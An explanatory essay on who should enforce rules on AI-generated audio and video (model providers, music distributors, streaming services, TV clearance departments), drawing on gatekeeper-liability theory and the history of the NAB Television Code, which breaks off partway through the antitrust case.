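# Broadcasters, podcast networks and streaming services as enforcers of rules on AI-generated media

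## Where a rule on synthetic media can be enforced

Synthetic media is audio, images or video that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. Most rules on it, whether written by governments, trade bodies or the companies involved, rely on either model providers or distributors to enforce them. Model providers build or offer the AI systems. Suno and Udio, for example, turn a typed description into a finished song. Distributors carry finished work to an audience, and include television networks and stations, streaming services such as Spotify, and the companies that host podcasts or list them in apps. The two groups have different information about a given work and different ways to act on it.

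### One song, from generator to listener

Suppose someone asks Suno for a ballad in the voice of a well-known singer. Suno knows more about the song's origin than any later company will, because it has the account, the prompt, any reference recording the user supplied, and the output. It can refuse the prompt, or make the song and place a mark in the file. After the download, Suno cannot tell whether the song ends up in a birthday video or on Spotify under another musician's name.

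To reach Spotify, the user needs a distributor, a company that sends musicians' recordings to streaming services. DistroKid and TuneCore are two of the best known. The American public radio station Michigan Public (2025) reported that distributors often pass songs on without any authentication. A distributor has the file, the customer's payment details and a count of the songs the customer has sent. It can also ask how a song was made. The distributor LabelGrid asks about AI in three separate fields, to distinguish an AI-written melody under a human vocal from a fully synthetic recording, and forwards the answers to the streaming services.

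A delivery company can also reject songs. TuneCore, according to the newsletter stvdio, no longer accepts fully AI-generated music from generators it calls "pirate studios", including Suno. TuneCore shares this policy with its parent company, Believe. The ban's effectiveness depends on how well TuneCore can tell which generator made a track, which Unchained Music's *Believe and TuneCore Draw the First Hard Line on AI Music Licensing* (2026) calls the operational test of the policy. A customer whom TuneCore rejects can also try a firm with looser rules. Outsiders struggle even to count the songs that get through. In October 2026 Universal and Sony, which are suing Suno, asked a court to make DistroKid reveal how many AI songs it delivers, as Houghton (2026) reported in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*.

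A streaming service knows little about where a song came from, but it can see which accounts play it, how often, and whether the plays appear to come from people. It also has the widest choice of sanctions. It can refuse the song, label it, leave it out of recommendations or withhold the royalties. Tidal has announced a ban on AI-generated music for mid-December 2026. Some services prefer that AI music be identified before it reaches them. Tidal expects delivery companies to identify it, according to SonoSuite's *AI Music Distribution* (2026), and Apple's AI labels depend on what uploaders voluntarily disclose, as PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?* points out.

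Listeners have the least to go on. Sayers (2026), in *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*, reported a study in which only 3% of listeners could tell AI music from human music, so nearly everyone depends on the information the service displays. A leaked report from one of the three major record companies found the same fully AI-generated release labelled on one service and unlabelled on another (Houghton, 2026, *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*). The record companies compete with this music and have a reason to publicise such gaps, but YouTube did update the tracks that journalists brought to its attention.

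An agency makes a television advertisement, perhaps with a video generator, and submits it to a network or station for clearance. Clearance is a distributor's review of an advertisement or programme before it airs, and the distributor can refuse to air it. The reviewers know who the advertiser is, can ask for the script and for evidence behind the claims, and expect to deal with the same agency again. But US law forbids broadcasters to alter or refuse a legally qualified candidate's advertisement because of its content (the no-censorship rule).

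A rule is much harder to enforce on podcasts. The producer uploads an episode to a hosting company, which stores the audio and publishes a feed, a public list of episodes that any podcast app can read. Usually nobody at the hosting company or the app company hears the episode before the public does. The host can close the account and an app can drop the show from its directory, but the producer can move to another host, and a listener can often add the feed to a different app by hand.

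### Four different rules

When a company announces a policy on AI content, it may mean any of four rules, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A disclosure rule requires makers to tell the audience that they used AI. Because it concerns how a work was made, it covers a harmless lullaby as much as a forged speech. It is difficult to decide how much AI use should count, since a singer who tidied a vocal with AI and a person who typed one sentence into Suno have both used it. LabelGrid's form therefore has four levels: no AI, minor assistance, material portions, and entirely AI-generated.

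A rule against imitating a real person without consent depends on whose voice or face appears and whether that person agreed. No analysis of the file can establish consent. A singer may license a clone of her own voice, and an impressionist may copy her without any software. The person imitated is often the best witness, and Spotify now offers artists a tool for reviewing releases before they go live (Time, March 2026).

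A rule against deception depends on context because it concerns what the audience comes to believe. The same cloned voice can be satire in a comedy show and fraud in an investment advertisement. Companies often combine this rule with the disclosure rule by requiring disclosure only when the audience might be deceived. According to SonoSuite, YouTube requires disclosure when AI content is realistic enough to mislead a viewer. Spotify told journalists that it does not label "AI personas" unless listeners might mistake them for humans.

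Flooding does harm through quantity, since ten thousand synthetic tracks from one account can crowd out other musicians and, with automated players, collect royalties that no listener generated. Deezer, a French streaming service, found that up to 85% of the streams on AI-generated music in 2025 were fraudulent, according to PYMNTS. The recording industry's international trade body, IFPI, has gathered delivery companies into an initiative against this fraud, though Houghton (2026), in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*, noted that key companies had yet to sign. An enforcer of this rule hardly needs to know whether AI was involved, because using automated players on human-made recordings is the same fraud.

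Someone who labels their uploads honestly can still break the rule against flooding alone, by uploading ten thousand instrumentals, or the rule against imitation alone, by uploading a single song in another person's voice.

### Provenance marks, declarations and detection

A company that distributes a file it didn't make has three ways to learn whether AI made it. It can look for a mark left by the generator, take the uploader's word, or guess from the sound or picture.

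A provenance mark is a watermark or attached record, added when a file is made, that gives its origin. A watermark is a faint pattern in the sound or image that people do not notice but matching software can find. The issuer of an attached record signs it cryptographically so that others can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered the file since. The best-known format for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which introduced it in 2021 and has backers including Adobe and Microsoft, according to Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?*. A valid mark is strong evidence of a file's origin, but a missing one proves very little, because some generators add none and converting or re-recording a file can remove the mark.

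A declaration is the uploader's own statement that a work was made with AI. It is easy to collect and can include details that no software could recover, such as who wrote the lyrics, but uploaders may lie. *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap* (Houghton, 2026) reports that SubmitHub, a site where musicians pitch songs to playlist curators, analysed a million tracks and found that 38% featured AI, yet 31% of creators denied it. Some of those creators may have been telling the truth, because the finding relies on SubmitHub's detector, which can make mistakes.

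Detection software estimates from the file itself whether AI made it. Developers typically train it on the output of known generators, whose audio carries small regularities that human recordings lack. When Deezer launched its system in 2025, its researchers acknowledged that it recognised only songs from certain tools and that people could bypass it (Michigan Public, 2025). Uploaders now use software that removes these regularities.

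AI-music detectors estimate the probability that a track is AI-generated. 404 Media found that one public tool rated a Spotify track 95% likely to have been made with Suno. King (2026) warns in *Human Enough?* that platforms can treat such an estimate as conclusive, at the expense of independent artists. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI music is among the uploads. A hypothetical detector might catch 95% of AI tracks and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. If 40,000 of 100,000 uploads were AI-generated, it would flag 38,000 tracks correctly and 600 by mistake, so about one flag in 64 would be wrong. If only 1,000 were AI-generated, it would flag 950 correctly and 990 by mistake, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A detector that works well for a music service could therefore be too unreliable for a catalogue where AI-generated work is rare.

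### When the law should recruit a third party

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) is the standard account of whom to recruit as an enforcer. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman examined when the law should impose liability on parties, such as the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent clients, who did not commit the misconduct but might have been able to prevent it. A gatekeeper, in his sense, provides support that the wrongdoer needs and can withhold it.

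Kraakman set four criteria for gatekeeper liability, which Zittrain quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006). The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. Gatekeepers' private incentives to prevent it must be missing or inadequate. There must be gatekeepers who "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", regardless of the wrongdoer's preferences and market alternatives. And legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the costs to innocent third parties.

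Serious misconduct that penalties cannot deter is a reason to want a gatekeeper at all. Much abuse of synthetic media fits, since an uploader with a throwaway account has little to lose. The rest of the account bears on who the gatekeeper should be, and it yields five conditions that a good enforcer of rules on synthetic media should meet:

1. It can recognise the material. This is Kraakman's detection at reasonable cost.
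2. It has the right to refuse the material. A gatekeeper works by withholding support, and a broadcaster holding a candidate's deepfake may know exactly what it has and still have to air it.
3. It gains by refusing, either because its customers reward it or because the law makes carrying the material expensive.
4. It controls enough of the routes to the audience that a refusal is more than a detour.
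5. It answers for its mistakes, so that the people it wrongly refuses do not carry the whole cost.

Scholars read Kraakman's condition about gain differently. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, takes him to require that gatekeepers already have an incentive, which saves the state the expense of disciplining them. In the criteria as Zittrain quotes them, the law steps in because that incentive is missing. On either reading, the enforcer needs a motive. The law can also discourage enforcement. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases in which one court excused the online service CompuServe in 1991 as a passive conduit, and another held Prodigy to a publisher's standard in 1995 because it screened its message boards. Together the rulings gave services a reason not to screen, until Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996.

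Huang also explains that control of the routes matters because wrongdoers seek out the least scrupulous of competing gatekeepers. Each gatekeeper therefore has a reason to be slightly stricter than its rivals, so that wrongdoers go to them instead. The result can be too much gatekeeping. Banks facing money-laundering penalties have left whole Caribbean countries, and innocent customers lost their accounts. Something similar may already have happened in music. DistroKid apparently began deleting tracks after Universal sued it, reportedly including human-made ones, according to Schlinger (2026), in *DistroKid mistet angeblich nicht nur AI-Slop aus*. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, warns that badly designed gatekeeping duties create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

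### The case for each group

One reason to enforce rules on synthetic media through distributors is that there are few of them. Millions of people can generate a song, but whatever tool they use, they depend on a small number of companies for listeners and money. Those companies also have context that a generator lacks, such as the artist's name on a release, the claims in an advertisement, and whether the same account has uploaded thousands of other files. There is also an economic argument in *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025). Courts and legislators excused platforms from liability partly because they assumed the market would lead platforms to police bad actors anyway, and Spier and Van Loo think that assumption was speculation.

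Product liability law offers a precedent. Martin (2021), in *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon*, describes Heather Oberdorf, who was blinded in one eye by a defective dog collar. She had bought it through Amazon from a seller that neither she nor Amazon could later find. Martin argues that Amazon should be liable when it can control a seller's access and profits directly from the sale. A streaming service is in much the same position when it takes a share of the revenue from a song whose uploader can't be traced.

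There is an equally serious case that model providers are the better place to enforce. They act before any copy exists, so refusing one prompt can make a thousand removals unnecessary. They also know what their own systems made, and a provider that marks every file gives everyone downstream a test that will almost never mistake a human recording for a synthetic one. Distributors can only estimate whether a recording is synthetic, and they may respond to liability by turning away risky speakers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, argued in *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) that gatekeeping duties make intermediaries less willing to host other people's speech.

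The same precedent also supports this side. Martin traces strict product liability to Roger Traynor, a justice of the California Supreme Court, who argued in 1944 that the maker of an exploding soda bottle should pay because it understood the product, while a retailer was a conduit "not himself able to test" it. By 1964 Traynor held retailers liable as well, since the retailer may be the only party the victim can reach, and he left maker and seller to divide the cost between themselves. The analogy is weaker for cloned voices because a defective bottle is defective wherever it is sold, while a cloned voice may be lawful in one setting and fraudulent in another, and its maker cannot know where it will be used.

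Rules on AI providers are hardest to enforce when models are openly shared. Anyone can download such a model and run it privately, where no company sees the prompt and the user can switch off any marking the developer built in. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of the sites that host these models, describes how Hugging Face, a leading host, has relied on licence terms to limit how people use them, and finds that this raises difficult questions of governance. Zittrain saw a similar problem twenty years ago, when file-sharing networks stopped using central servers and regulators lost the intermediary they had relied on. He expected regulators to turn to the people who wrote the software. But the developers of an open music model no longer control it after release, so the next company that can refuse a song made with it is the one delivering the song.

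## How television clearance departments screen advertising and programmes

American television networks were refusing to air some material long before AI could generate video from text. At most networks, a standards and practices department does this work. Its editors read scripts, watch finished commercials and can block either. They now apply the same procedure to commercials made with AI.

### Where the departments came from

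The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Standards and Practices* traces clearance departments back to early radio. In 1921, according to this history, radio engineers had instructions to throw an emergency switch if a performer strayed onto an unsuitable subject. The networks later kept an organist in a standby studio to play over a speaker who went too far. By the late 1930s they had "continuity acceptance" procedures for checking advertisements against federal law and their own policies. Some other accounts start with the quiz-show scandals of the late 1950s, when the public learned that producers had been feeding answers to favoured contestants, and hold that the networks created the departments to protect themselves from further embarrassment. The museum's history treats the scandals as one of several events that enlarged existing departments. Another was Orson Welles's 1938 radio play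 *The War of the Worlds*, which imitated news bulletins about a Martian landing.

The procedures of the late 1930s are a better starting point than the 1921 story, because network staff were by then clearing advertisements in today's sense. The engineers in the 1921 story worked for individual stations, since the first national network, NBC, began only in 1926. The scandals led the networks to hire more clearance staff and give them more to check.

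No statute required the networks to set up these departments. Radio and television entered people's homes uninvited, and broadcasters feared that an offended audience would ask the government to step in. They also made their money by selling advertisers access to that audience, and the Museum of Broadcast Communications treats keeping the audience together as the departments' main purpose. The networks therefore had their own reasons to refuse material, which met the third of the five conditions, a gain from refusing.

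By 1985 each of the traditional networks employed at least 80 people to screen programmes and advertising. They reviewed every episode of every series twice, first as a script and then as recorded. They also screened more than 50,000 advertisements a year in some 70 product categories. Programme review later loosened more than advertising review did. New owners took over the networks, editors stopped checking every episode of established series, and cable channels such as HBO, which relied on subscriptions, showed sex and violence that no broadcaster would have carried. The broadcasters then relaxed their own limits somewhat and put warnings on the programmes.

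### One advertisement, from storyboard to air

In a hypothetical toothpaste commercial, a dentist claims that the product whitens teeth twice as fast as the leading brand, and a delighted customer agrees.

The agency first sends the network a storyboard, a sequence of drawings with the script, before filming. An editor reads it and sends back a written report. *Obtaining Network Clearance*, a guide from the Association of National Advertisers, ranks this preliminary review as the most important step because the network decides then whether to accept the idea. This is also the cheapest time to change the idea.

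Clearance editors most often ask for evidence. A claim such as "twice as fast" needs independent clinical or consumer research, which federal rules already require the advertiser to have on file before the commercial runs. FindLaw's *I Have a Great Commercial, So Why Won't the Networks Air It?*, written while *NYPD Blue* was still on the air, advised agencies not to send the editor too much paperwork. Comcast Advertising's *Advertising Content Guidelines* (2026), which cover commercials on Comcast's cable systems and websites, require proof of an expert's expertise. Under the same guidelines, customers in a commercial should be real, or the commercial must tell viewers that they aren't. Comcast can also ask the agency to authenticate a testimonial and provide any releases, the forms in which performers consent to appear.

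Then the editor considers taste. Matthew Margo of CBS told FindLaw that viewers choose a programme knowing roughly what to expect, but commercials "arrive unannounced". A network could therefore show nudity in a police drama and still object to cleavage in a fast-food commercial.

If a network objects for a legal reason, such as a lack of evidence for a claim, the agency must supply the evidence or cut the claim. If the objection is based on network policy, the agency can argue its case. Rich Gitter of NBC found it most persuasive when agencies showed him similar commercials that the network had approved. The agency can also appeal to the head of clearance or bring a scientist to meet the network's research staff. If the rival toothpaste maker disputes the comparison, the networks have court-like procedures for hearing both companies.

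If the research supports "faster" but not "twice as fast", the agency rewrites the line, films the commercial and submits it with the script as produced. The editor checks the commercial against the approved storyboard and accepts or refuses it. The agency has to do this with every network on its schedule, and local stations can still decide for themselves whether to air it.

Comcast reserves the right to withdraw approval after granting it. Many online commercials load through a tag, a piece of code that fetches the video from elsewhere, so an advertiser could get one video approved and then put another behind the same tag, which was not possible with tape. Comcast reviews the tags regularly and may refuse any replacement it has not approved.

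Clearance depends very little on an editor's ability to spot a falsehood by watching. Advertisers want the airtime, so they have to produce the proof. A clearance editor, unlike a music service running detection software, can hold a commercial until somebody explains it. An advertiser who gets a wrong decision can also dispute it with a named person. The process takes time and staff, and it suits a business where each item is worth a lot of money.

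### Why sales staff don't decide

Clearance departments operate independently of sales, according to FindLaw. A salesperson who has just sold an expensive slot is a poor judge of whether the commercial should air. Harvey Dzodin of ABC said the legal reason is that broadcasters must operate in the public interest. The networks own stations that need licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and a run of deceptive commercials could put those licences at risk. Commercials that offend viewers can also harm a network, though more slowly.

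The separation is limited because clearance editors also apply sales policies, such as a ban on mentioning another network's shows. Greenbaum reported in *CNN Rejects Trump Campaign Commercials* that Disney once barred Netflix's advertising from most of its networks. A company can therefore use its right to refuse advertising against competitors as well as to protect viewers. Comcast reviews a commercial only after the buyer has placed an order, so every refusal threatens a sale that is already agreed.

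Many local stations had no separate clearance department. The station manager often cleared commercials along with everything else, and owners often judged managers by the station's profits.

### How consistently stations decided

*Acceptance of Products for Television Advertising*, by Rotfeld, Abernethy and Butler, tested whether the rest of the industry was as careful as the networks in screening advertising. Earlier research had described the three big networks and a few large stations. For this study, the researchers sent a questionnaire to all 836 commercial stations in a trade directory for December 1986, and 426 replied.

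On average, stations asked for evidence for 10% of the commercials submitted to them and ultimately rejected 3%. Some stations asked for evidence for almost every commercial, while 6% never asked for any. In the previous six months, 11% had not rejected a single commercial. Stations that asked for evidence more often also tended to reject more commercials (a correlation of 0.525, where 1 is perfect).

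The researchers also asked which products a station would never advertise. Liquor was refused by 86% of stations, pornography by 83% and abortion services by 67%. About half refused contraceptives, and about half refused handguns. Only 2% refused beer or wine. All of these were legal to sell, so the stations' restrictions went beyond the law, and did so unevenly. Restrictions on contraceptive advertising were already changing. Because of AIDS, one company that owned several stations had begun to accept condom commercials, but only late at night, and only if they mentioned preventing disease and did not mention preventing pregnancy.

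Stations that were stricter about taste also tended to be stricter about truth, but the link was weak. Those that readily accepted commercials for feminine hygiene products were less likely to ask for evidence or to reject any commercials, with correlations of about −0.2.

These are managers' reports of their own conduct, and half the stations did not reply. Careful stations were probably more likely to reply, so actual screening was probably laxer than the survey suggests. The 3% rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own, because advertisers who expect a check will fix a commercial before they submit it. The variation between stations is better evidence of inconsistency, since stations across the country were judging similar commercials. Rotfeld and colleagues concluded that one station's refusal could be trivial to an advertiser, who could easily buy time on another station with a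 similar audience.

The networks were more alike in their written guidelines, but they still often disagreed about individual commercials. Rotfeld and colleagues reported that CBS and NBC had halved their advertising clearance staff over three years. The cuts mattered beyond the networks, because a station may approve a commercial if it believes a network has already checked it.

Broadcasters abandoned the shared NAB Television Code in 1982. In 1985 the FCC stopped expecting stations to check the reliability of every prospective advertiser, and stopped expecting larger stations to make a greater effort. For a doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Market Structure, Profitability and Organization Size on Commercialization*, Wicks (1989) then surveyed station managers across the country by post to test whether a station's market, profitability and size predicted how formally it cleared advertising.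 Wicks found some relationships, and the results also supported the idea that managers adjust their advertising practices to make airtime more attractive to viewers and advertisers. If that is right, stations without a legal duty treat clearance as a business decision, and the wide variation that Rotfeld and colleagues found is to be expected.

### Britain's single clearance office

British broadcasters avoid much of this inconsistency by sharing one office, Clearcast, which reviews commercials for television and video on demand before they run. The commercial broadcasters pay part of the cost, so advertisers can use the service without paying for it directly, The Media Leader reported. Clearcast's staff apply an outside code for broadcast advertising, which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces. The ASA can ban a commercial after it has aired, so the reviewers are in effect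 predicting what it would decide.

Gantzias (1995), in *Regulation of Television Advertising in the United Kingdom*, traced the arrangement to the strict terms on which Britain allowed commercial television in 1955. Parliament deregulated the industry's economics in 1990, but Gantzias found the control of advertising content "remarkably intact", with procedures much like those of 1964. In the United States, deregulation in the same period also extended to screening.

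If Clearcast refuses an advertisement, the advertiser cannot take it to a more lenient British channel. A mistaken refusal is therefore harder to escape in Britain than in the United States, where an agency can try another network.

British advertising rules apply however an advert is made. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* states this for the CAP Code, which governs advertising outside broadcasting. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, the Advertising Association's voluntary *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) recommends that advertisers decide whether to disclose AI based on the risk of harm to consumers. On this approach, an airline that generates a sunset behind its logo would have little to disclose, but a skincare company that generates the "after" photograph has a serious problem, as it would have had with a retouched photograph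 thirty years ago.

In September 2026 Clearcast also announced iClear, an AI tool that checks scripts, images and videos for online campaigns against the CAP Code and explains what might break it. The first version covers food and drink, alcohol, gambling, harm and offence, and misleading claims. A companion service, allClear, offers review by Clearcast's staff, who will help to defend a campaign they have cleared if the ASA investigates it. Both services are optional, because online advertising in Britain needs no approval before it runs. They will help careful advertisers avoid expensive mistakes, but fraudsters who use AI clones of celebrities have no reason to submit their videos.

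### Clearing commercials made with AI

In June 2025 Kalshi, which lets people bet on the outcome of events and calls itself a prediction market, wanted a commercial for the NBA Finals within two days. It hired the director P.J. Accetturo, who used Google's Gemini to help write a script and prompts, and Google's Veo 3 to generate the video. He needed 300 to 400 attempts to get 15 usable clips. The finished 30-second commercial shows a bride fleeing the police in a golf cart, a farmer lounging in a pool full of eggs, and people shouting their predictions for the title. Kalshi told NPR for *An AI video ad is making a splash* that the AI tools cost less than $2,000.

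Accetturo posted online that "Network TV actually approved" the ad. It is less clear which company approved it. PetaPixel's *The ‘Most Unhinged’ AI-Generated Gambling Ad Ran During the NBA Finals* (2025) reported that ABC approved it and ran it during the third game. NPR reported that it ran in YouTube TV's stream of that game. YouTube TV is Google's internet service carrying ABC and other channels, and such services often sell some of the commercial slots themselves. If this was such a slot, Google made the generator and also sold the airtime.

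ESPN's *Commercial Integration & Scheduling Guidelines* (October 2025), which cover ESPN's broadcasts on ABC, require agencies to submit clearance material at least seven days before a commercial airs. If the same rule held in June, a commercial made in two days would have needed an exception. This slightly favours NPR's version, though networks may well make exceptions during the Finals.

Whoever cleared the commercial had no obvious reason to refuse it. It made no claim that needed a laboratory study, its characters were fictional, and nobody would mistake the farmer's egg bath for a news report. An editor would naturally have asked about betting. Comcast's rules of February 2026 support this, as they set detailed conditions for prediction markets and name Kalshi as an example. The company must have the right federal registration, leave elections out of the commercial and warn viewers about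 the risk of loss. The rules cover AI in half a sentence, in a ban on false claims that extends to "fake or deceptive content such as deepfakes".

Comcast's older rules apply to more synthetic media than that half-sentence suggests. Its rule on testimonials already requires advertisers to tell viewers when a "satisfied customer" is not an actual customer, including when the customer is AI-generated. Re-enactments of real events must be labelled, whether or not they are generated. Editors could also discover a synthetic performer without detection software if they ask for the actor's signed release.

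Other sellers of television advertising have also written rules about how commercials affect viewers. The *Advertising Guidelines* (2026) of Universal Ads, a platform for buying commercial time, contain no separate rule for AI, but they require any commercial that viewers might mistake for a newscast to display "This is an ad" throughout. This rule works equally well for a human newsreader and an AI-generated one, because the reviewer only has to look at the screen.

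Distributors are also beginning to supply AI generation tools. Disney, which owns ABC, offers advertisers a tool that makes finished commercials from a brand's existing images and guidelines. Disney needs no declaration of how those commercials were made because it has the record, but it also has a new reason to want more of them on the air.

New York, by contrast, bases its disclosure requirement on the use of AI itself. Its law took effect on June 9, 2026 and covers "synthetic performers", which News 12 (2026) described as digital creations that appear to be real people. The definition excludes anyone recognisable, so a cloned celebrity falls under other laws. *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), from the law firm Croke Fairchild, calls it notable that advertisers must conspicuously disclose a synthetic performer even if nothing in the commercial is misleading.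 The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law doesn't define a single violation, so a commercial that runs 500 times could cost the advertiser $1,000 if all the airings count as one violation, or nearly $2.5 million if each counts separately.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), the text that became law, requires the business that "produces or creates" an advertisement to disclose a synthetic performer, but only if the business actually knows about the performer. It exempts the media that carry the advertisement, including television networks and stations, cable systems and streaming services. If Kalshi ran its commercial in New York today, Kalshi would have to add a disclosure, but the network would not have to check for one.

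An earlier New York State Senate bill by the same sponsor, Senator Michael Gianaris, had no exemption for the media. It also covered a business that "publishes, disseminates, circulates" an advertisement, so a station could arguably have been liable. There is a fair case for the exemption, since a station may have no idea how an agency made a crowd scene, and even the earlier bill applied only to those with actual knowledge. But when liability depends on knowledge, a station that asks how an advertisement was made risks liability it could avoid by not asking. Prodigy was in much the same position when it screened its message boards in the 1990s. A duty to ask and keep the answer on file would have avoided that problem, and clearance departments already do this for other claims.

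Enforcement now depends on complaints. Consumers can't sue under the law, and the state attorney general's office has begun to receive its first complaints, according to Net Influencer, which relayed reporting by Bloomberg Law. Advertising lawyers in the same article criticised the law for exempting audio advertisements and leaving unclear whether a generated face in the background of a crowd needs a disclosure. One of them, Robert Freund, doubted that viewers are harmed merely because a person who looks real is not. Viewers will also find it hard to complain about a performer they took for human. An editor in a clearance department sees the commercial before broadcast and can ask the agency directly whether a performer is AI-generated.

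Advertisers have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. PPC Land (2026) reported that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade body, cited a New York University study in which disclosing AI reduced an online advertisement's click-through rate by 31.5%. The bureau used the finding to argue against blanket labelling, and its disclosure framework is voluntary. Clicks are a poor guide to how television viewers respond, but a network that insisted on labels could expect advertisers to make the same argument.

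Distributors often have more power over programmes than over advertising, because they pay for the programmes. In August 2025, Netflix published guidance requiring the companies that produce its films and series to tell it how they plan to use generative AI. They also need written approval before they use it in final footage, to alter or recreate a performer's likeness, or with personal data or material that belongs to somebody else. Netflix can enforce these rules through its contracts. It does not need software to detect AI in finished episodes, because producers must disclose their plans before work begins and risk their contracts if they conceal them.

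## The NAB Television Code and the antitrust case against it

From 1952, American television stations also shared an industry code, a set of content or advertising rules that competing companies adopt together. This was the Television Code of their trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB). The main weakness of separate clearance departments is that an advertiser can take a refused commercial to another station. A shared code can fix this, but it requires competitors to agree on how they will do business, and antitrust law forbids many such agreements. In 1982 a federal judge struck down one of the Code's advertising rules, and the NAB soon gave up the whole Code.

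### Earlier codes for radio

Broadcasters had tried to regulate themselves before. In 1926 the government lost its power to assign radio frequencies, and stations began to interfere with one another's signals. The NAB asked all 536 stations to promise in writing to keep to their old frequencies and hours. Only 150 responded, according to MacCarthy (1995) in *Broadcast Self-Regulation*, and no station would volunteer to leave the air for the good of the others. The interference lasted until Congress passed a radio law in 1927.

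The radio code of 1939 had more effect. It barred stations from selling time for controversial opinions, and the NAB used it against Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest who bought time across the country for his political broadcasts. Stations stopped selling to him, and by September 1940 he was off the air. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) approved, because the stations carrying Coughlin had not given his opponents enough time to reply. After the FCC ruled in 1945 that stations should sell time for controversial views, the NAB gave up this power and rewrote the radio code as a guide for individual stations, with no committee to enforce it.

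### What the Television Code covered

The NAB, then called the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, wrote the Television Code in 1951, while a senator was proposing a citizens' board to review programmes. The published text, *The Television Code* (1952), described television as a guest in the home. It banned profanity and attacks on religion and told stations not to treat divorce casually. It regulated costumes, dancers' movements and camera angles, and a review board was to send stations a list of words to avoid. The ACLU, which had welcomed the 1939 radio code, attacked this one as illegal censorship.

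Under the advertising rules, stations were to refuse commercials for hard liquor, fortune-telling, betting tips and intimate products that were "unsuitable conversational topics in mixed social groups". The rules also included suggested limits on advertising time, such as six minutes in an hour-long evening programme.

Two of the 1952 rules would apply to synthetic media as written, because they regulated what viewers would believe, however a scene was made. Dramas could not imitate news in a way that misled or alarmed viewers. A dramatised commercial could include statements by a doctor, dentist or nurse only if a real member of the profession was describing actual experience or the commercial made plain that it was a dramatisation. An AI-generated dentist would break the second rule unless viewers could tell that the scene was staged.

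### The seal and the stations that lost it

Any station could subscribe to the Code, whether or not it belonged to the NAB. Subscribers paid a fee and could show the Seal of Good Practice on screen. The Harvard Crimson's *Spirits on the Air* (1961) reported that stations that had cancelled their subscriptions said others joined because they hoped to win advertising contracts and to renew their FCC licences more easily.

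The NAB's television board could suspend a subscriber by a two-thirds vote for a "continuing, willful or gross violation." The station could ask for a hearing first, and the proceedings were confidential. A suspended station lost only the seal and stayed on the air.

In spring 1959 the NAB revoked the seals of eight stations and 11 others left the Code, cutting the number of subscribers from 303 to 284. It then revoked the seals of 13 more for carrying commercials for Preparation H, a haemorrhoid remedy. In *More teeth for the tv code*, a column in the advertising magazine *Sponsor*, McMillin praised the NAB's courage but doubted that the public would notice, since few people had ever seen the seal on their screens.

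Subscriptions recovered after the quiz-show scandals, as stations feared regulation and the NAB appealed to them to join. Television Digest's *Code Recruits Enlist* (1959) counted 282 subscribers among 560 stations in late November. Two stations resigned at the same time, saying their markets were too poor for them to follow the rules on commercials. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1960) reported that the NAB had a record 378 subscribers by the end of January.

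In 1961 the NAB created the post of Code Authority director. The Code Authority's staff monitored stations, answered questions about the rules and reviewed films and commercials before broadcast. Anderson (1965), in *The Historical Development of Broadcast Program Standards*, found that the Code Authority had little influence on the networks' own programmes. In 1962, after ABC had shown an episode of the drama *Bus Stop* that 25 of its stations refused to carry, the NAB asked the networks to let it see doubtful programmes in advance. ABC and CBS refused. CBS argued that a central reviewer would always tend to "play it safe", and cited an episode of *The Defenders* about abortion that critics had admired. The Code Authority's director had approved the episode, but CBS thought he had been too timid about it. In the end each network agreed only to ask for advice when it wanted to.

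Anderson reports that the NAB never tried blacklists or boycotts against stations because it feared the antitrust laws. Newton Minow, a former FCC chairman, joked that in broadcasting's self-regulation "no one ever gets punished".

The Code was weakest where refusing advertisements would have cost the most. Broadcasters gave up liquor advertising, but cigarettes brought in about a tenth of broadcast advertising revenue. In 1964 the NAB barred stations from presenting cigarettes in ways that were aimed at young people or suggested that smoking promotes health, but it still allowed cigarette commercials. MacCarthy suggests that the NAB's failure to go further may be why Congress banned all cigarette advertising on television.

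Yet the Code did control which commercials reached a national audience. According to *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (Greene, 1982), the main ruling in the antitrust case, more than 65% of commercial stations subscribed by 1978, and they accounted for about 85% of viewing. The NAB had told another federal agency that national advertisers had to comply with the Code "to gain access to the networks". Because national advertisers could not do without the networks, they had more reason to comply than individual stations, which could lose their seal without much harm.

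### The government's complaint

The US Justice Department sued the NAB on June 14, 1979. The department's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (1979) challenged only the rules on the amount and format of advertising, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Stations had earned more than $3.6 billion from advertisers in 1977, and the government argued that they had suppressed price competition by jointly limiting commercial time.

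The case covered three sets of rules:

- **Minutes.** A station affiliated with a network could run nine and a half minutes of commercials and similar material in an hour of prime time, plus 30 seconds of promotions, and 16 minutes in other hours. Independent stations could run 14 minutes an hour in prime time.
- **Interruptions.** An affiliate could interrupt an hour-long prime-time programme four times, with no more than four commercials in a row.
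- **Products.** A commercial shorter than 60 seconds could not advertise two or more unrelated products.

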